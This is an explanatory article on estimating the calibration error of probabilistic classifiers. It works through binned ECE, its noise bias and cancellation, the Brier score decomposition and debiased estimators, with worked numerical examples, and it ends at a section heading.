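# What makes a good estimator of calibration error: bias, consistency, data needs, settings and computing cost

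## What is calibration error, and what is asked of an estimate of it?

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, the events she calls 20% likely happen 20% of the time, and so on for every probability she uses. Calibration error is how far her forecasts depart from this. The idea comes from weather forecasting, but it applies to any classifier that outputs probabilities, such as a spam filter or a diagnostic model. Interest grew after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) found that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated, with confidence well above their accuracy. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 ways to measure calibration. Calibration error depends on frequencies that nobody can observe, so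 we have to estimate it from a limited set of cases with known outcomes.

Checking a forecaster by hand is simple in principle. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, which sorts 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were a bit low. It followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, so those were about right.

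Calibration can only be checked on groups of forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast wasn't wrong, because 70% allows for some dry days. Lane gives an example of two cases, both assigned a probability of 0.7, where the event happens in only one. The errors are 0.3 and 0.7, but we can't tell from either error whether 0.7 was the right probability. If there are ten such cases and the event happens in seven, its frequency matches the predicted probability exactly.

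Calibration matters most when somebody acts on the probabilities. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed event, the best rule is to act only when the probability is above 4/(4+1) = 0.8, as Silva Filho and colleagues work out. But this rule is best only if events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time.

### The definition, and the part of it nobody can see

Write $X$ for what is known about a case (today's pressure readings, a patient's history), $f(X)$ for the probability that the forecaster or model assigns to the event, and $Y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model is calibrated when

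$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X).$$

The left side is the average outcome among all cases that receive the same probability. Since outcomes are zeros and ones, this average is the frequency of the event. The calibration curve plots this frequency against the stated probability. For a calibrated model, the curve is the diagonal, where frequency equals probability.

The true calibration error is the average distance between the curve and the diagonal over the whole population of cases. It comes in an absolute form (also called L1) and a squared form:

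$$\text{absolute: } \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X)\big|\,\big] \qquad\qquad \text{squared: } \; \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X)\big)^2\big]$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on half of all days and a 30% chance on the other half. It rains on 80% of the days in the first group and 30% of those in the second. The gap is 0.1 half of the time and zero otherwise, so the absolute error is 0.05 and the squared error is 0.005. The absolute error is easier to interpret because it is the average amount by which the predicted probabilities are off, as Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-ECE*. The squared error gives large gaps more weight. Some papers report its square root, which here is 0.07, so results from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

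Everything in these formulas is available except $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$, which Berta and colleagues note "is never observed". Each case yields only a zero or a one, and a model with continuous output almost never gives the same probability twice. If it gives 0.7312 to only one patient in the data, the observed frequency at 0.7312 is just that patient's outcome. Guo and colleagues conclude that no finite sample is enough to compute this conditional expectation. An estimator therefore has to pool outcomes from cases with similar probabilities and assume that the calibration curve doesn't jump around between them. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, stress that without some assumption about the distribution, such as smoothness, no method can estimate the error reliably.

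Papers use the term "expected calibration error" (ECE) in different ways. Many, such as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), use it for the population quantity. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) instead reserves ECE for an estimate computed from a sample and calls the target the true calibration error. Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to read the E as "estimated". Calling the target "true calibration error" and the usual estimate of it "binned ECE" avoids the confusion.

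### The reliability diagram and the binned ECE

The usual estimate starts from a holdout set of labelled cases not used to build the model. The analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and sorts the cases into them by predicted probability. The bins can cover equal ranges of probability (equal-width bins) or hold equal numbers of predictions (equal-mass bins). For each bin, the analyst computes the mean prediction and the observed frequency of the event, then plots the observed frequency against the mean prediction in a reliability diagram. A point below the diagonal marks a bin where events happened less often than predicted.

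Some older diagrams plot each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the mean prediction, which can be misleading. Silva Filho and colleagues give an extreme example with two predictions, 0 for an event that doesn't happen and 1 for an event that does. Both predictions are perfect, but with two bins the points are plotted at 0.25 and 0.75, so each looks wrong by 0.25. The diagram also doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues note, so a large gap may come from only a few cases.

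The binned ECE turns the diagram into one number and weights each gap by the size of its bin. With $M$ bins, $n$ cases in total, $n_m$ cases in bin $m$, mean prediction $\bar p_m$ and observed frequency $\bar y_m$,

$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\big|.$$

Here is a made-up record of 20 rain forecasts in three equal-width bins.

| Bin | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap |
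|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.85 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.225 |

The weights are 8/20, 4/20 and 8/20, so the binned ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.13. On this record the forecaster was off by 13 percentage points on average, mostly because the confident forecasts of rain were too confident.

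The binned ECE can change with the choice of bins even when the forecasts and the weather stay the same. Suppose the two rainy days in the middle bin had forecasts of 0.40 and 0.45, and the two dry days had forecasts of 0.55 and 0.60. If the analyst splits that bin at 0.5, the lower half has a mean forecast of 0.425 and a frequency of 1, and the upper half has a mean forecast of 0.575 and a frequency of 0. Both gaps are 0.575, and the binned ECE rises from 0.13 to 0.245. If she instead puts all 20 days into a single bin, the mean forecast is 0.50 and the frequency is 9/20, or 0.45, so the binned ECE is only 0.05.

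Opposite errors in the middle bin can cancel, a problem that *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) discusses at length. Two days are also far too few to estimate a frequency reliably, so the bin's averages are subject to sampling error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* describes both problems. We can't tell from these four days which one is responsible. Wider bins make the cancellation worse, while narrower bins increase sampling error because each holds fewer days.

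### More than two possible outcomes

The forecasts so far concern one event that happens or doesn't, which is the binary case. A classifier that chooses among several classes outputs a probability for each class, and these probabilities can be called calibrated in several senses.

Top-label calibration (or confidence calibration) considers only the class with the highest probability. When that probability is 0.8, for example, the model should be right 80% of the time. Guo and colleagues used this version, which is the most common. It ignores the probabilities of all the other classes. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two classifiers that look at the same image and both assign 0.9 to "no creature", but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to a person and the other to an animal. A self-driving car might need to react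 differently to these two predictions, but a top-label check treats them as identical.

Class-wise calibration runs the binary check on each class separately. Full multiclass calibration is stricter and requires the whole list of predicted probabilities to match the class frequencies among all cases that receive that exact list. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-class model that passes the top-label and class-wise checks but fails the full one. Two of its predictions, made equally often, are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Class 1 gets 0.1 in both, but it occurs 20% of the time after the first and never after the second. These frequencies average 10%, so the class-wise check detects no error.

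The estimated error also depends on which type of calibration is measured. For one set of 30 predictions over three classes, with five bins, Silva Filho and colleagues get a class-wise error of 0.179 and a top-label error of 0.212. Full multiclass calibration is the hardest to estimate because the bins must cover every combination of probabilities, and most end up empty. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021) report in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* that it is almost never used in practice because of the computation required.

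With two classes, class-wise and full calibration both reduce to the binary definition. Top-label calibration doesn't quite, although Silva Filho and colleagues and Vaicenavicius and colleagues say it does. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 on half of all days, and it rains on 80% of them. On the other half, the model gives rain a probability of 0.3, and it rains on 40% of them. Both forecasts are off by 0.1. The top label is "rain" on the first half and "dry" on the second, always with a probability of 0.7. It is right on 80% of the first half and 60% of the second, which averages to 70%, so the top-label error is zero.

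### Why not just use the Brier score?

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better. It needs no bins and anyone can compute it case by case, which makes it tempting as a measure of calibration. But it measures calibration and something else together. Writing $C$ for $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$, the expected score splits into two parts:

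$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(C - f(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[C(1 - C)\big].$$

The first part is the squared true calibration error. The second, the refinement loss, is large when the forecasts fail to separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives a version for samples that splits the refinement loss into the uncertainty of the outcomes minus a term that grows as the forecasts separate the cases better. Its calibration part still requires bins, so the difficulty remains.

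Suppose it rains in a city on half of all days. One forecaster says 50% every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones, and her Brier score is 0.25. Another says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one. His Brier score is far better, at 0.01, yet his true calibration error is 0.10, because it always rains when he says 90% and never when he says 10%. He is probably the better forecaster overall, but his Brier score doesn't show how far to trust his 90%. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists the belief that a low score means good calibration as a misconception.

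The picnic example also shows that a forecast with zero calibration error may not be useful. Silva Filho and colleagues advise reporting both kinds of measure.

### Bias, variance and consistency

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into an estimate. Binned ECE with three equal-width bins and binned ECE with ten are different estimators. To judge an estimator, it helps to imagine applying it to many samples. Suppose the forecaster's habits never change, and an analyst computes the binned ECE for many new batches of 20 days. The estimates will vary from batch to batch because the weather varies.

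Bias is the average of those estimates minus the true value. If the true calibration error is 0.05 and the estimates average 0.12, the bias is +0.07. Nobody can compute the bias on real data, because the true value is unknown, but it can be computed in a simulation where the true value is known. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) averages estimates over 1,000 simulated datasets and compares the average with the true value. The binned ECE is too high on average, most of all for a perfectly calibrated model.

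Variance describes how widely the estimates scatter around their average. In the 20-day record, one more rainy day in the top bin would have lowered the binned ECE from 0.13 to 0.08. Even if all eight forecast probabilities in that bin were exactly right, chance would typically make the observed frequency differ from the mean forecast by about 0.12. With a hundred times as many days, the typical difference would shrink to about 0.012. An estimator can have high variance and low bias, or low variance and high bias, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high.

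A consistent estimator converges to the true value as the sample grows. It may still be biased at every sample size, as long as the bias and the scatter both shrink to zero. An inconsistent estimator can settle on a wrong value. For example, the odd pattern in the middle bin could be real, with rain on every day forecast at 0.40 or 0.45 and none on days forecast at 0.55 or 0.60. If all four forecasts were equally common, three fixed bins would show practically no gap there even after a million days.

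### The five criteria

Posocco and Bonnefoy set out what they wanted from an estimator of calibration error before testing several on synthetic data. They have five requirements:

1. The estimate should not depend much on the settings the user picks, such as the number of bins.
2. It should be good, with low variance, even when the holdout set is small.
3. It should have low bias once there is a sufficient amount of data.
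4. It should be consistent.
5. It should take a reasonable amount of time to compute.

They also say the metric itself should "*specifically quantify calibration*", which rules out the Brier score. Nixon and colleagues ask for the same. Posocco and Bonnefoy would also like a metric to reflect that some mistakes are worse than others, though they concede that the true calibration error doesn't.

The third requirement is rather lenient because it asks for low bias only when data are plentiful, and the people who most need a good estimate often have a small holdout set. For them, "good" in the second requirement has to include low bias. Other lists overlap with this one. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), which is about how to define approximate calibration, also asks for measurement that needs little data and computing, and finds that no single notion satisfies all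 four of its requirements.

When an estimate depends on the settings, two teams can report 0.05 and 0.245 for the same 20 forecasts without either making an arithmetic mistake, and a vendor can choose the bins that make its product look best without saying so. This dependence also makes it harder to compare methods in research. Nixon and colleagues found that the ranking of recalibration methods, which adjust a model's probabilities after training, changed drastically with the choice of calibration measure.

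Poor data efficiency mostly hurts people with few labels. A hospital that wants to check a diagnostic model on its own patients may have only a hundred confirmed diagnoses. If the estimated calibration error is 0.04 one month and 0.12 the next while the model stays the same, the hospital can't tell whether anything is wrong.

The direction of an estimate's bias matters. An estimate that is too high leads people to recalibrate a model that didn't need it, and Silva Filho and colleagues warn that logistic calibration, a standard recalibration method, will make an already calibrated classifier worse. If the estimate is too low, a bad model stays in use. Someone who acts only on forecasts above 0.8 would then act on a forecast of 0.85 even if such events happened just 63% of the time. Because the bias of the binned ECE tends to shrink as the sample grows, a model tested on 200 cases can also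 look worse than an equally good model tested on 5,000.

An inconsistent estimator can waste money spent on labels. The natural response to a doubtful estimate is to collect more labels, but if the estimator is inconsistent, the extra labels may only make the user more certain of a wrong answer.

Computing time is often the least of these concerns for a single estimate, but people rarely need just one. A common way to measure an estimate's uncertainty is bootstrapping, which Lane describes. It involves drawing a new dataset from the old one with replacement, computing the metric again, and repeating this many times. At one minute per estimate, a thousand repetitions take almost 17 hours.

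## Why does the binned estimate find error in a perfectly calibrated forecaster?

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 20 days, it will rain on 14 of them on average, but the chance of exactly 14 is only about 19%. If it rains on 16 days, the observed frequency is 0.80 and the gap from the forecast is 0.10. If it rains on 12, the frequency is 0.60 and the gap is again 0.10, because the binned ECE ignores the sign. Over many batches of 20 days, the signed gaps would average out to zero, but absolute and squared gaps would not because they are never negative. Luck alone therefore gives a perfectly calibrated forecaster a positive estimated calibration error on average.

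Binning also pushes the estimate down, because opposite gaps within a bin can cancel. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, call the effect of chance "statistical bias" and the effect of averaging "binning bias". Plainer names are noise bias and cancellation.

### How much error does chance add?

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster we can work out the noise bias by hand. Suppose an analyst has $n$ outcomes and sorts them into $B$ equal-mass bins, so that each bin holds $n/B$ cases. The gap in a bin is the average difference between outcome and prediction. For a case with probability $p$, this difference is zero on average and has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n/B$ independent differences divides the variance by $n/B$, so in a bin of predictions near $p$ the gap has standard deviation

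$$s = \sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Unless the bins are very small, the gap roughly follows a normal distribution around zero. The average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. All the bins have equal weight, so the last step is to average over them:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{binned ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi n}} \times \text{the mean of } \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

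If the predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mean of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is $\pi/8$, or about 0.39. With 200 outcomes and 10 bins, the square root in front is 0.178, so the expected binned ECE is about 0.07 even though the true error is 0. With 2,000 outcomes the estimate still averages about 0.022, because ten times as much data reduces the noise bias only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$.

The spread of the estimates does not reveal this bias. By the same normal approximation, the binned ECE of this forecaster has a standard deviation of about 0.017 at 200 outcomes, so most samples give a value between 0.05 and 0.09, and a value near zero is very unlikely. With 2,000 outcomes the standard deviation falls to about 0.0055, but the average falls in the same proportion and stays four standard deviations above zero. An analyst who looks only at how much the estimate varies would confidently conclude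 that the forecaster is miscalibrated.

The noise bias also depends on which probabilities the forecaster uses. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 200 outcomes and 10 bins, the formula gives about 0.09 if all her predictions are close to 0.5, and about 0.04 if they are all close to 0.95.

One way to deal with this is to compare the measured value with what a perfectly calibrated model would produce. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), which trains neural networks to infer the settings of a simulator, calculates the binned ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread over the bins in the same way. At every number of bins the researchers examined, the measured value fell within the range that would contain 95% of the values produced by chance alone. A similar check for any model is to draw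 artificial outcomes from its stated probabilities, compute the binned ECE, and repeat this many times. If the artificial outcomes typically give 0.07, a value of 0.07 for the real outcomes is no evidence of miscalibration.

### How does averaging hide error?

Suppose a forecaster uses two probabilities within one bin, 0.60 and 0.65, equally often. It rains on 70% of the days she calls 60%, and on 55% of the days she calls 65%. Each forecast is off by 0.10, so the true calibration error is 0.10. But her mean forecast in the bin is 0.625, and it rains on 62.5% of the days, so the gap between the two averages is zero and more data won't change it.

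Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true error, whatever the bins. For absolute error, *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that this follows from the triangle inequality, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values.

Binning can hide almost all of the calibration error. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which every prediction is very close to 0.5. Within each bin, the event always happens when the prediction is in the lower part and never when it is in the upper part. The proportion of predictions in each part makes the bin's event frequency equal its mean prediction. The binned error is therefore zero, even though every prediction is off by at least 0.49. Someone who knows the bins can build such a case for any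 choice of bins.

Real calibration curves are presumably less extreme. Binning hides absolute error only if the curve crosses the diagonal inside a bin, because only gaps of opposite sign cancel. If a model is overconfident throughout a bin, binning hides none of its absolute error. Binning can still hide squared error when all the gaps have the same sign. If half the predictions in a bin are too high by 0.05 and half by 0.15, the average absolute gap is 0.10 with or without binning, but the squared error drops from 0.0125 to 0.01. Futami and Fujisawa also bound how much absolute error equal-width bins can hide. If the slope of the calibration curve never exceeds $L$ in size, cancellation removes at most $(1+L)/B$. Binning misses the error of the forecaster who predicts 0.60 and 0.65 because her curve falls steeply, from 0.70 to 0.55, between those two predictions.

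Kumar and colleagues looked for cancellation in a real image classifier. They recalibrated a VGG16 network with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to the model's outputs, and measured its calibration error (the root of the squared version) on 25,000 ImageNet images. The estimate was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They take this as a sign that errors were cancelling out within the wider bins. That is probably part of the explanation, but noise bias also grows with the number of bins, so the rise alone doesn't prove cancellation. When they repeated the test for absolute error on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, the error bars were too wide to support a conclusion.

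Chatterjee and Barber give a formula for the squared version of the binned estimate that contains both errors. Leaving out a factor that matters only when some bins are likely to be empty, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{squared binned estimate}] \approx \sum_{m=1}^{B} w_m\,\mu_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{B}\sigma_m^2 .$$

Here $w_m$ is the share of all predictions that fall in bin $m$, $\mu_m$ is the average signed gap in that bin over the whole population, and $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance in that bin of the difference between outcome and prediction. The sum over $\mu_m^2$ is the true error that remains after gaps of opposite sign within each bin cancel. The sum over $\sigma_m^2$ is noise bias. For a perfect forecaster whose predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, every $\mu_m$ is zero and the noise bias is $B/(6n)$. With 200 outcomes and 10 bins, that is 0.0083, and its square root is 0.09.

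Noise bias and cancellation can offset each other, which leaves the estimate close to the true error by accident. The forecaster who says 0.60 and 0.65 has a true squared error of 0.01. With 20 days in the bin, the squared gap averages about 0.012, but all of it is noise. With 2,000 days it averages 0.0001, so more data makes the estimate worse here.

Since the errors have opposite signs, the binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average, as Futami and Fujisawa point out. They also prove that noise moves the estimate by at most $\sqrt{2B\ln 2/n}$ on average when the bins have equal width. That bound holds for any forecaster, but it is too loose to use as a correction. At 200 outcomes and 10 bins it is 0.26, nearly four times the 0.07 in the worked example.

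In practice, noise often pushes the estimate above the true error. Berta and colleagues tested estimators on classifiers that were mostly well calibrated and whose true error they knew. Most of the estimators that, like the binned ECE, fit a calibration curve to the evaluation data itself overestimated the true absolute error on 69% to 98% of the draws.

### Why does a good forecaster get the largest bias?

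We derived the noise bias for a true gap of zero. We can see what happens with other gaps by varying the forecast for a single bin of 20 days on which the true chance of rain is 50%. The standard deviation of the observed frequency is 0.11 whatever the forecast. These averages again use the normal approximation.

| Forecast | True gap | Average measured gap | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 | +0.09 |
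| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | less than +0.01 |

When a forecast is exactly right, sampling noise in either direction makes the measured gap larger. If the forecast is far too high, noise enlarges the gap in some samples and shrinks it in others, so it averages out. The bias is therefore greatest when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* reports this pattern for every estimator it tested, including the binned ECE.

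Once models are reasonably well calibrated, the binned ECE mostly measures noise, which makes it hard to judge how much recalibration has improved a model. In the table, removing a true gap of 0.10 entirely lowers the average measured gap only from 0.12 to 0.09. A method that leaves a true gap of 0.05 gets an average of 0.10, which is hard to tell from 0.09 on a small sample.

Binned ECE can just as easily show a false improvement. Histogram binning recalibrates forecasts by replacing every prediction in a bin with the frequency observed there. If we apply it to the perfectly calibrated forecaster with 200 outcomes and 10 bins, her binned ECE on those same outcomes falls from about 0.07 to exactly zero. But her true error rises from zero to about 0.07, because the new predictions fit the random variation in the sample. On 200 fresh outcomes, binned ECE would again average about 0.07 for the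 original forecasts and about 0.10 for the recalibrated ones. That ranks the two correctly, although the original forecasts' true error is still zero.

Noise bias also exaggerates how much recalibration can help. Perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score by exactly the squared calibration error. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, warned that the usual sample estimates overstate how good a score a forecaster could reach this way. The perfect forecaster in the example has a Brier score of about 0.167. Judging by her squared binned error of 0.0083, recalibration could cut this by 5%, but it can't cut it at all. The bias also affects the choice between recalibration methods. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that choosing by binned ECE led to the same method as choosing by a fitted model of the truth for only 3 of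 10 image classifiers.

### Subtracting the noise

If the true gap in a bin is $\delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $s$, the squared measured gap averages $\delta^2 + s^2$. The noise adds $s^2$ whatever $\delta$ is, so an analyst can estimate $s^2$ from the data and subtract it without knowing $\delta$. This doesn't work for absolute gaps, because their bias changes with the true gap, as the table shows.

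Weather forecasters found this correction first. Since Murphy's work in the early 1970s, they had split the Brier score into three parts, one of which, "reliability", is the squared calibration error. Murphy grouped forecasts by the exact probability issued, which works when forecasters stick to round values such as 0.1 and 0.2. By the 2000s, forecasts were usually sorted into bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that with binning the three parts no longer add up to the Brier score, and that two more terms are needed to account for variation inside the bins. When they applied this to forecasts of Pacific sea surface temperature, the estimated reliability term was zero with a single bin and grew as they added bins.

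Those extra terms account for what binning leaves out, but they do nothing about sampling noise. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, took that up. They showed that the standard method overestimates the reliability term and that no version of the decomposition can be entirely free of bias, and they proposed one with smaller biases. Bröcker's paper of the same year also recommended better estimators. Kumar and colleagues brought the correction into machine learning in 2019, where it goes by the name of the debiased estimator. In the notation of the binned ECE, it is

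$$\text{debiased squared error} = \sum_{m=1}^{B} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\bar y_m - \bar p_m)^2 - \frac{\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)}{n_m - 1}\right].$$

The fraction inside the brackets estimates the variance of the bin's observed frequency. Its denominator is $n_m - 1$ rather than $n_m$ because $\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)$ is slightly too small on average in a finite sample, and the smaller denominator exactly corrects for this. If all the forecasts in a bin are equal, the subtraction is right on average, whatever the true frequency. A bin with a single forecast can't be corrected, because the variance can't be estimated from one outcome.

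We can apply this correction to the top bin of the 20-day record from the previous section. The bin held 8 forecasts with a mean of 0.85, and it rained on 5 of the 8 days, a frequency of 0.625. The squared gap is 0.225², or 0.051. The estimated variance is 0.625 × 0.375 / 7, or 0.033. Subtracting it leaves 0.017, so by this estimate about two thirds of the squared gap is due to chance.

The other bins come out below zero. The bottom bin has a squared gap of 0.01 and an estimated variance of 0.027, which gives −0.017. The middle bin has no gap, but with only 4 forecasts its estimated variance is 0.083, so it contributes −0.083 before weighting. Over the whole record, the ordinary squared estimate is 0.024 and the debiased one is −0.017.

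An unbiased estimator of squared error must sometimes give negative values when the true error is zero, because its estimates vary but must average zero. A negative value means that the gaps are smaller than chance would typically make them. With 20 forecasts that is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that this forecaster is calibrated.

### How well does the correction work?

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) tested the corrected estimate on artificial forecasts. The forecaster uses six probabilities equally often. Five are exactly right, but the sixth is 100% when the true chance is 55%, so her true mean squared calibration error is 0.034. In 100 samples of 250 forecasts each, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0012. With only 100 samples, a miss of 0.0012 is about what chance would produce. The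 correction lowered the estimate by 0.0044 on average, close to the 0.0043 that theory predicts. The corrected estimate varied very slightly more between samples, but its average squared distance from the true value was about 5% smaller.

Siegert also applied it to ten years of daily forecasts of the probability that the next day's maximum temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above normal for the season. There were more than 3,000 forecasts in 10 bins. The ordinary estimate of the squared error was 0.0009 and the corrected one was 0.0004, so over half of the apparent miscalibration was noise, even with that much data. The remaining 0.0004 is within one estimated standard deviation of zero. That standard deviation may be too small, because Siegert treated successive days as independent, and the weather on one day is often correlated with the weather on the next.

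The correction has a further benefit when there are many bins. In the ordinary estimate, every bin adds positive noise, so the total noise grows in proportion to the number of bins. After the subtraction, the remaining errors are positive in some bins and negative in others, so they partly cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that the remaining error grows only with the square root of the number of bins. They checked this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, drawing repeated samples from 7,000 images and treating the value on all 7,000 as the truth. With 100 bins, the debiased estimates were much closer to that value. With 10 bins, it was less clear which estimator was better, although the debiased one avoided very large errors.

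The last step often brings back some of the bias that the correction removed. Many papers report the square root of the squared error, and a negative number has no real square root, so the usual fix is to replace negative estimates with zero. Berta and colleagues do this in their tests. Siegert proposes a gentler variant that limits the correction so that no part of the Brier score leaves its possible range. Either way, the negative estimates no longer fully balance the positive ones, so the average is too high. For the perfect forecaster with 200 outcomes and 10 bins, whose true error is zero, clipping at zero and then taking the root gives an average of roughly 0.025, compared with 0.09 without the correction.

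Taking the square root also biases the estimate downward, even when no value is negative. Suppose the true squared error is 0.01, and the debiased estimate is 0 half of the time and 0.02 the other half, so it is right on average. Its square root is 0 half of the time and 0.14 the other half, which averages 0.07, although the root of the true value is 0.10. Clipping raises the result while the root lowers it, and which effect is larger depends on the unknown true error. It is safer to average or compare debiased estimates in squared form, including negative values, and to take a root only at the end if a reader needs one.

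For absolute error, Kumar and colleagues propose a rougher correction. They treat the observed frequency in each bin as the true one, simulate new frequencies around it, measure how much this extra noise raises the binned ECE, and subtract that amount. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this came much closer to the true error than the ordinary estimate did, though they call the method a heuristic and prove nothing about it. The correction is too small because the observed gaps already contain noise, and the simulated noise raises them by less than the original noise did. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the simulated noise multiplies the average gap by only $\sqrt{2}$, so the method removes about 41% of the noise bias and lowers the 0.07 in the worked example to about 0.04.

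None of these corrections fixes cancellation. In Chatterjee and Barber's formula, the debiased estimator removes the sum over $\sigma_m^2$ and leaves the sum over $\mu_m^2$, in which opposite errors have already cancelled. It therefore estimates the binned error, which is at most the true error. When cancellation is severe, the correction can move an estimate further from the true error. For the forecaster who says 0.60 and 0.65, the ordinary squared estimate on 20 days averaged 0.012, which happened to be close to the true 0.01. The debiased estimate averages almost exactly zero with either 20 or 20,000 days of data.

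## Can the bias be removed, or at least given a known direction?

No estimator of absolute error is unbiased in every situation, however many outcomes it uses. Berta and colleagues prove this in the simplest setting, with an argument that goes back to Halmos's 1946 paper *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*.

A forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and it actually rains on a fraction $t$ of days, so her true calibration error is $|t - 1/2|$. An analyst records $n$ independent days and applies some rule $T$ that turns the record into an estimate. Any particular record with $k$ rainy days has probability $t^k(1-t)^{n-k}$. The average estimate is the sum, over all possible records, of the estimate times the probability of the record:

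$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{\text{records } y} T(y)\, t^{k(y)}(1-t)^{n-k(y)}.$$

The rule's expected value is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, whatever numbers the rule assigns. For the rule to be unbiased, this polynomial would have to equal $|t - 1/2|$ for every $t$, which is impossible because $|t - 1/2|$ has a corner at $t = 1/2$ and polynomials have no corners. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help, because an average of polynomials is still a polynomial.

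Two days of data are enough to show why an attempt at an unbiased estimator fails. The estimator consists of three numbers, its estimates after zero, one and two rainy days. To be right on average at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, it must give 0.5 when both days are dry or both are wet. To be right on average at $t = 1/2$, where the true error is zero, it must then give −0.5 after one wet day and one dry day. Its average estimate is therefore $2(t-1/2)^2$, which at $t = 3/4$ is 0.125, half the true error of 0.25.

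Squared error doesn't have this problem, because $(t - 1/2)^2$ is itself a polynomial. Berta and colleagues also show the converse, that every polynomial of degree at most $n$ is the average of some estimator, so two outcomes are enough for squared error. Take two days with the same forecast $p$ and multiply their residuals (outcome minus forecast). Since the days are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

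$$\mathbb{E}[(Y_1 - p)(Y_2 - p)] = (t-p)^2.$$

Averaging this product over all pairs of days gives the debiased estimator for a single repeated forecast. One outcome isn't enough, because it can only produce polynomials of degree one.

The proof rules out zero bias for absolute error, but the bias can still be small. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by smoothing the corner of the absolute value function at zero. An absolute gap $|u|$ is the larger of $u$ and $-u$. The paper replaces this maximum with a weighted average that favours the larger value, which for a single gap equals $u\tanh(\beta u)$. This smooth function is zero when the gap is zero and approaches $|u|$ as $\beta$ grows. If $\beta$ grows at the right rate with the sample size, the bias becomes negligible compared with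 the random error, and ordinary confidence intervals become valid. The method needs a good enough separate estimate of the calibration curve, and not too many predictions whose gap is tiny but not zero. Because this is a large-sample result, it guarantees little with 200 outcomes. For small samples, a more modest goal is to know the direction of the bias.

### Fitting and scoring on the same outcomes

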